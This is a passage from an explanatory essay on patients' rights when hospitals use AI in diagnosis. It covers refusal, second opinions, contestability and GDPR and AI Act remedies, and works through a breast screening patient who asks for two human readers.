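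They reply that, besides the right to refuse automated decisions, patients should have a right to be offered one when it is likely to produce a better result than human involvement would, even if no doctor can explain it. This respects patients who value accuracy most, but health services would have to provide both kinds of care.

Another objection is that patients have no right to choose their doctor's other tools. One patient in a study of stroke care, *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, said, "You don’t ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers". Few participants shared this view, and many wanted patients to have a say.

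Ploug and Holm give three replies in defence of special rights for patients whose care involves AI. First, explaining a diagnosis is partly a moral act, in which a doctor judges what a particular patient needs to know, and they expect AI to outperform doctors at diagnosis long before it can do this. Second, automation bias and loss of skill can lead doctors to give up their own judgment. Third, an AI model that does not change over time gives the same output for the same data, so running it again only repeats any error, whereas a doctor can look again and notice a mistake.

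These replies are convincing when the software supplies the judgment, but much less so when a radiologist has read the scan independently. The third reply also applies to ordinary laboratory equipment. If a faulty machine misreads a blood sample, it may misread the same sample again, and the sensible remedy is to test the sample on another machine. The third reply therefore supports a right to a second opinion better than a right to refuse.

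The hardest objection to a right to refuse AI is that doctors have less time for other patients if some insist on care without it. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* considers refusal of language models less compelling when it would require hospitals to maintain parallel staff or workflows. But according to *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, a right to refuse is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. If both are correct, the right is weakest in hospitals that have already replaced staff with AI, which is where patients need it most. Some respondents to the PEG-AI survey raised this problem, asking whether patients could still refuse once radiologists had lost the skill to report scans or were no longer available.

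*The ménage à trois of healthcare* proposes letting patients accept or reject AI separately at each step of their care. This would cost hospitals even more, because with AI at four steps they would have to be ready for 16 combinations of choices.

### A second opinion instead of a refusal

Ploug and Holm conclude that a right to a second opinion would protect patients better. Their argument has five premises:

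1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect patients less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

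The health service would have to provide the second opinion, not just allow patients to seek one. Ploug and Holm see this as a necessary addition to risk-based regulation such as the AI Act. Regulators decide which risks are acceptable for the whole population, but they cannot deal with the risk to a particular patient in a particular clinic. They also give patients no say in which risks to accept.

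Ploug and Holm suggest that a different AI system, rather than a doctor, could provide the second opinion. This might cost little if many companies offered competing products. The suggestion is their main reply to the objection about clinicians' time. Patients could perhaps choose between an AI and a physician, though they think the evidence may eventually favour offering only the AI.

Much then depends on premise 4 and on how independent the second program is of the first. Suppose two programs each miss 100 of 1,000 tumours. If their errors are unrelated, the second will find about 90 of the 100 that the first missed. If both were trained on similar images and 60 of the tumours they miss are the same, the second will find only 40 of those 100. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what makes one AI opinion independent of another. A second program also does not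 help patients who object to AI on political grounds.

A second opinion is also currently possible only when care is not urgent, because another doctor needs time to study the case. A second AI system could be fast enough for emergencies, but patients would still need a reason to ask for its opinion, and those with a reassuring but wrong result usually have none.

The right to refuse is still part of this debate, alongside the right to a second opinion. In lecture slides, Holm (2024) lists a right to "human only" care together with rights to a second opinion and to effective contestation. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug and colleagues call in a more recent commentary for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly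 available data.

### What the law provides

Medical law lets patients decline an intervention but does not guarantee them the same intervention without AI. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that under UK law, patients may refuse treatment because they distrust AI, but medical professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run. It is unclear whether a patient could refuse to let AI analyse slides of their tissue. The difficulty is similar in the EU, because consent law is much clearer about what doctors do to a patient's body than about who or what later examines the images.

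The AI Act gives patients no right to object when a health professional uses AI to diagnose them, as van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot point out in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*. Poland's code of medical ethics comes closest to a right to refuse, because it requires doctors to have the patient's consent to use AI. But it does not oblige hospitals to provide additional staff for patients who refuse.

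Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to the processing of their data for reasons connected with their particular situation, if the controller's legal basis is a public task or its legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A general dislike of AI is probably not enough, but a patient might succeed with evidence that the software performs badly for people with a condition like theirs. The right does not apply if the controller relies on a legal obligation instead.

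#### Human intervention, a hearing and contestation

When a hospital may lawfully make a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR or the law authorising the decision lets the patient obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

If the software in arrangement B files a patient's chest scan as normal, the patient can ask for a radiologist to look at it, mention a persistent cough, and demand that the hospital withdraw the result. Van Kolfschooten notes that the hospital has no express duty to act on what the patient says. But a radiologist who ignored the cough would hardly be conducting a meaningful review, so the right to be heard may protect patients more than the lack of an express duty suggests.

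The right to ask for a human and the right to contest the result are separate. In van Kolfschooten's view, requesting human intervention is not the same as requesting a different outcome, and a hospital might even use an automated process to settle a dispute. Patients who want both a human reviewer and a correction should therefore ask for both.

As van Kolfschooten explains, these rights come late because meaningful human involvement earlier would take the decision outside Article 22. By the time patients can use them, the hospital has already processed their data. How much the delay matters depends on the decision. Nobody can take back a wrong dose of insulin, but a radiologist who finds a tumour a week after the software missed it can still help the patient.

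In arrangement A, where Article 22(3) normally does not apply, the patient can still ask for another reading or complain, but whether anyone has to respond depends on national law and the hospital's own rules.

### What patients need to know to contest an AI diagnosis

A right to contest is of little use to patients who do not know what to challenge. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) therefore interprets explainability as effective contestability, meaning that patients should receive the information they need to dispute a diagnosis. It derives 13 items of information from patients' rights to privacy and to protection against harm and discrimination.

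| Dimension | What the patient should be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Data use | 1. Types of personal data used; 2. Their sources |
| Bias | 3. Data used to train the system; 4. Who labelled them; 5. Tests for bias |
| Performance | 6. How well the system performs; 7. How its performance was tested; 8. Main factors behind this diagnosis; 9. Alternative diagnoses and their probabilities; 10. What would lead to a reconsideration |
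| Division of labour | 11. What the AI did; 12. What health professionals did; 13. Who is responsible |

Each dimension supports a different kind of objection. A patient might discover that the software used an outdated medical record, that its developers never tested it on people of the patient's ethnic group, or that it is unreliable for small tumours. Information on the division of labour could show that the doctor who signed the report only confirmed the software's answer.

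Bias is the hardest of the four for a patient to contest alone. Ploug and Holm cite an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient who was not selected could not have discovered the bias from their own case. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients with an initial indication of bias should be able to have their case investigated, for example by rerunning the system with suitably changed data.

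Ploug and Holm would always require hospitals to tell patients that a professional received and used AI advice. Developers and hospitals would need to have the rest of the 13 items ready for patients who contest the advice, but hospitals would not have to give them to every patient. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. Hospitals would also have to train staff to help patients judge whether they have grounds to object.

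Critics could call this a double standard, since doctors cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning either. Ploug and Holm agree that doctors are in some ways "black boxes" and want contestability requirements for them too. These would have to differ from the requirements for AI, because it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data.

Ploug and Holm argue that hospitals can keep using their most accurate models, even if explainable systems are less accurate, because contesting a result does not require following every calculation. Collecting the information and training staff would cost money but would not affect the models' performance. This is convincing for most of the list, but not for item 8, because for images hospitals often have only heat maps, which can mislead. Item 9 is also difficult for software that gives only one score and considers no other diagnosis.

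EU law covers some of the items on this list. The GDPR's ordinary right of access includes the categories of data and any available information on where the data came from. After a solely automated decision, the patient can also demand an explanation of the result. No general rule entitles a patient in arrangement A to all 13 items.

### The proposed charter of digital patients' rights

Patients' rights are scattered across many laws, so *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) proposes collecting them in one EU document. The charter would restate established rights, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and add five new ones.

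Two of these rights concern human involvement. The right not to be subject to automated medical decisions would, under certain circumstances, let patients refuse care based on AI and receive a less automated or non-automated alternative. It would go well beyond Article 22 of the GDPR because it would also cover systems that only assist a doctor. The right to meaningful human contact, which the Dutch Rathenau Institute had proposed earlier, protects personal interaction as part of human dignity. It matters most for people who depend on others, such as care home residents looked after by robots. A hospital could satisfy this right by having staff talk with a patient about a scan, even if no radiologist had read it.

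The other new rights concern mental privacy, digital health literacy and access to new health technologies, the last of which could conflict with the right to refuse automation. If a hospital can afford new software or enough radiologists for patients who refuse it, but not both, the charter offers no clear way to choose.

Van Kolfschooten would prefer a binding regulation in the long term but suggests starting with a non-binding Council Recommendation. Like the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the new charter would apply to Member States only when they implement EU law. The new charter is an academic proposal, although *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* mentions it as an example of regulation under way in the EU.

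Van Kolfschooten anticipates criticism of her charter by drawing on the debate about "neurorights", proposed human rights against the misuse of brain technology. Critics of neurorights have argued that existing rights are sufficient, that precise laws and better enforcement would help more than new rights, and that adding rights devalues the old ones. She accepts that similar objections could apply to her charter and that formal recognition is not enough without specific rules for medical AI, ways to enforce the rights in court and practical tools for health professionals.

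The claim that existing rights are sufficient is weaker here, because no general EU rule guarantees patients an alternative without AI. The objection about enforcement is harder to answer, because a non-binding charter could influence how courts interpret existing law but would not fund the radiologists needed to provide that alternative.

### A screening patient who asks for two human readers

Suppose two radiologists used to read every mammogram in a public breast screening programme. To save time, the programme has replaced the second radiologist with AI. One radiologist still reads each image, and another settles disagreements between the first radiologist and the AI. The programme invites a woman who has no symptoms but has dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. She asks for two human readers because she doubts that the software can detect tumours in dense tissue.

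#### The request under each right

She clearly has the right to refuse the intervention, but she would then have no mammogram. In most EU countries, consent law gives her no firm basis for accepting the X-ray but refusing the software. In Poland she could withhold consent to the AI, but the programme would not have to replace it with a second radiologist. Her mammogram could then be read by only one radiologist, which may be worse than having it read by two radiologists or by one radiologist with AI.

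An objection under Article 21 of the GDPR has the same weakness. Her dense tissue is a reason connected with her particular situation, and evidence that this product performs badly on dense tissue would make the objection much stronger. If she succeeded, the programme would have to stop using the AI on her images, but Article 21 does not require it to add another reader.

She cannot rely on Article 22(3) of the GDPR either, as long as a radiologist properly examines her images. If the software alone had cleared her, the article would entitle her to only one human reviewer, which she already has. The AI Act's human oversight duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and they do not require two human readers.

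The proposed rights might not help. Ploug and Holm's right to refuse AI guarantees that physicians make the diagnosis, but not that two of them do, and the same is true of the alternative in van Kolfschooten's charter. If patients had a right to a second opinion, the programme could reply that the AI is the second opinion. That would be reasonable if the radiologist reads the images before seeing the AI's result, but not if the AI's marks are already on the screen.

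Whether the programme should voluntarily agree to provide a second human reader depends on how many women ask for one. Suppose it screens 100,000 women a year and a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. The extra readings would take 20 hours if 1,000 women asked and 800 hours if 40,000 did. The last figure is 40% of the time the AI was supposed to save. The programme could accept a small number of requests, but it would need a fair rule in case they became common.

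The medical argument for her request is not strong in general, because an AI second reader can perform about as well as a human one. A good response would be to check the software's results for women with dense tissue. If those results were poor, the programme should offer all these women a second human reader, whether or not they ask.

#### Where she can complain

Suppose the programme refuses, she has the mammogram anyway, and both the radiologist and the AI find nothing. Eighteen months later, doctors diagnose her with breast cancer. She can turn to four kinds of bodies, each with different powers.

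| Body | What it can do for her | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The screening programme or hospital | Reread the images, provide her data and correct the record | It is investigating its own work |
| The data protection authority | Order access to her data, stop unlawful processing and often impose fines | It cannot award compensation or decide whether the reading was negligent |
| The market surveillance authority | Investigate the software and have unsafe products corrected or withdrawn | It does not decide her individual claim |
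| The courts | Enforce her rights and award compensation | She may have to prove fault, a defect or a breach, and the harm it caused |

A woman who wants to contest her screening result should start with the screening programme, because it holds the images and can have someone reread them quickly. She can request the images, the radiologist's report and any stored AI score under her right of access. The programme normally has a month to respond. She should also ask whether the radiologist saw the AI's result first, although the right of access may not cover this.

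If the programme refuses to release her data, she can complain free of charge to the data protection authority under Article 77 of the GDPR. The authority could also examine whether the human review was a formality, which would make Article 22 relevant. If the authority doesn't deal with her complaint or tell her about its progress within three months, she can go to court under Article 78.

The AI Act provides a separate route under Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot point out that this includes patients. The right covers AI medical devices. A footnote in the charter proposal says it does not, but that exclusion is in Article 86, on explanations. A more serious problem is that a complaint about poor human oversight of the screening software would achieve little before August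 2028, when the relevant duties begin. Until then, the patient can report a suspected serious incident to the national authority for medical devices.

Article 79 of the GDPR lets a patient enforce her data protection rights in court, and Article 82 provides compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including distress. Neither helps if the programme handled her data lawfully but missed a tumour. She would then need to bring a negligence claim under national medical law, or a product liability claim if the software was defective.

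All of these cases are hard to prove. Van Kolfschooten notes that patients may not know their rights have been violated and may lack access to the evidence, such as training data showing that a system's developers left out people like them. The programme's refusal to provide two human readers would barely help the woman's case, since no law clearly entitled her to them. The old images would help more, because an independent radiologist could use them to judge whether a competent reader should have seen the tumour.
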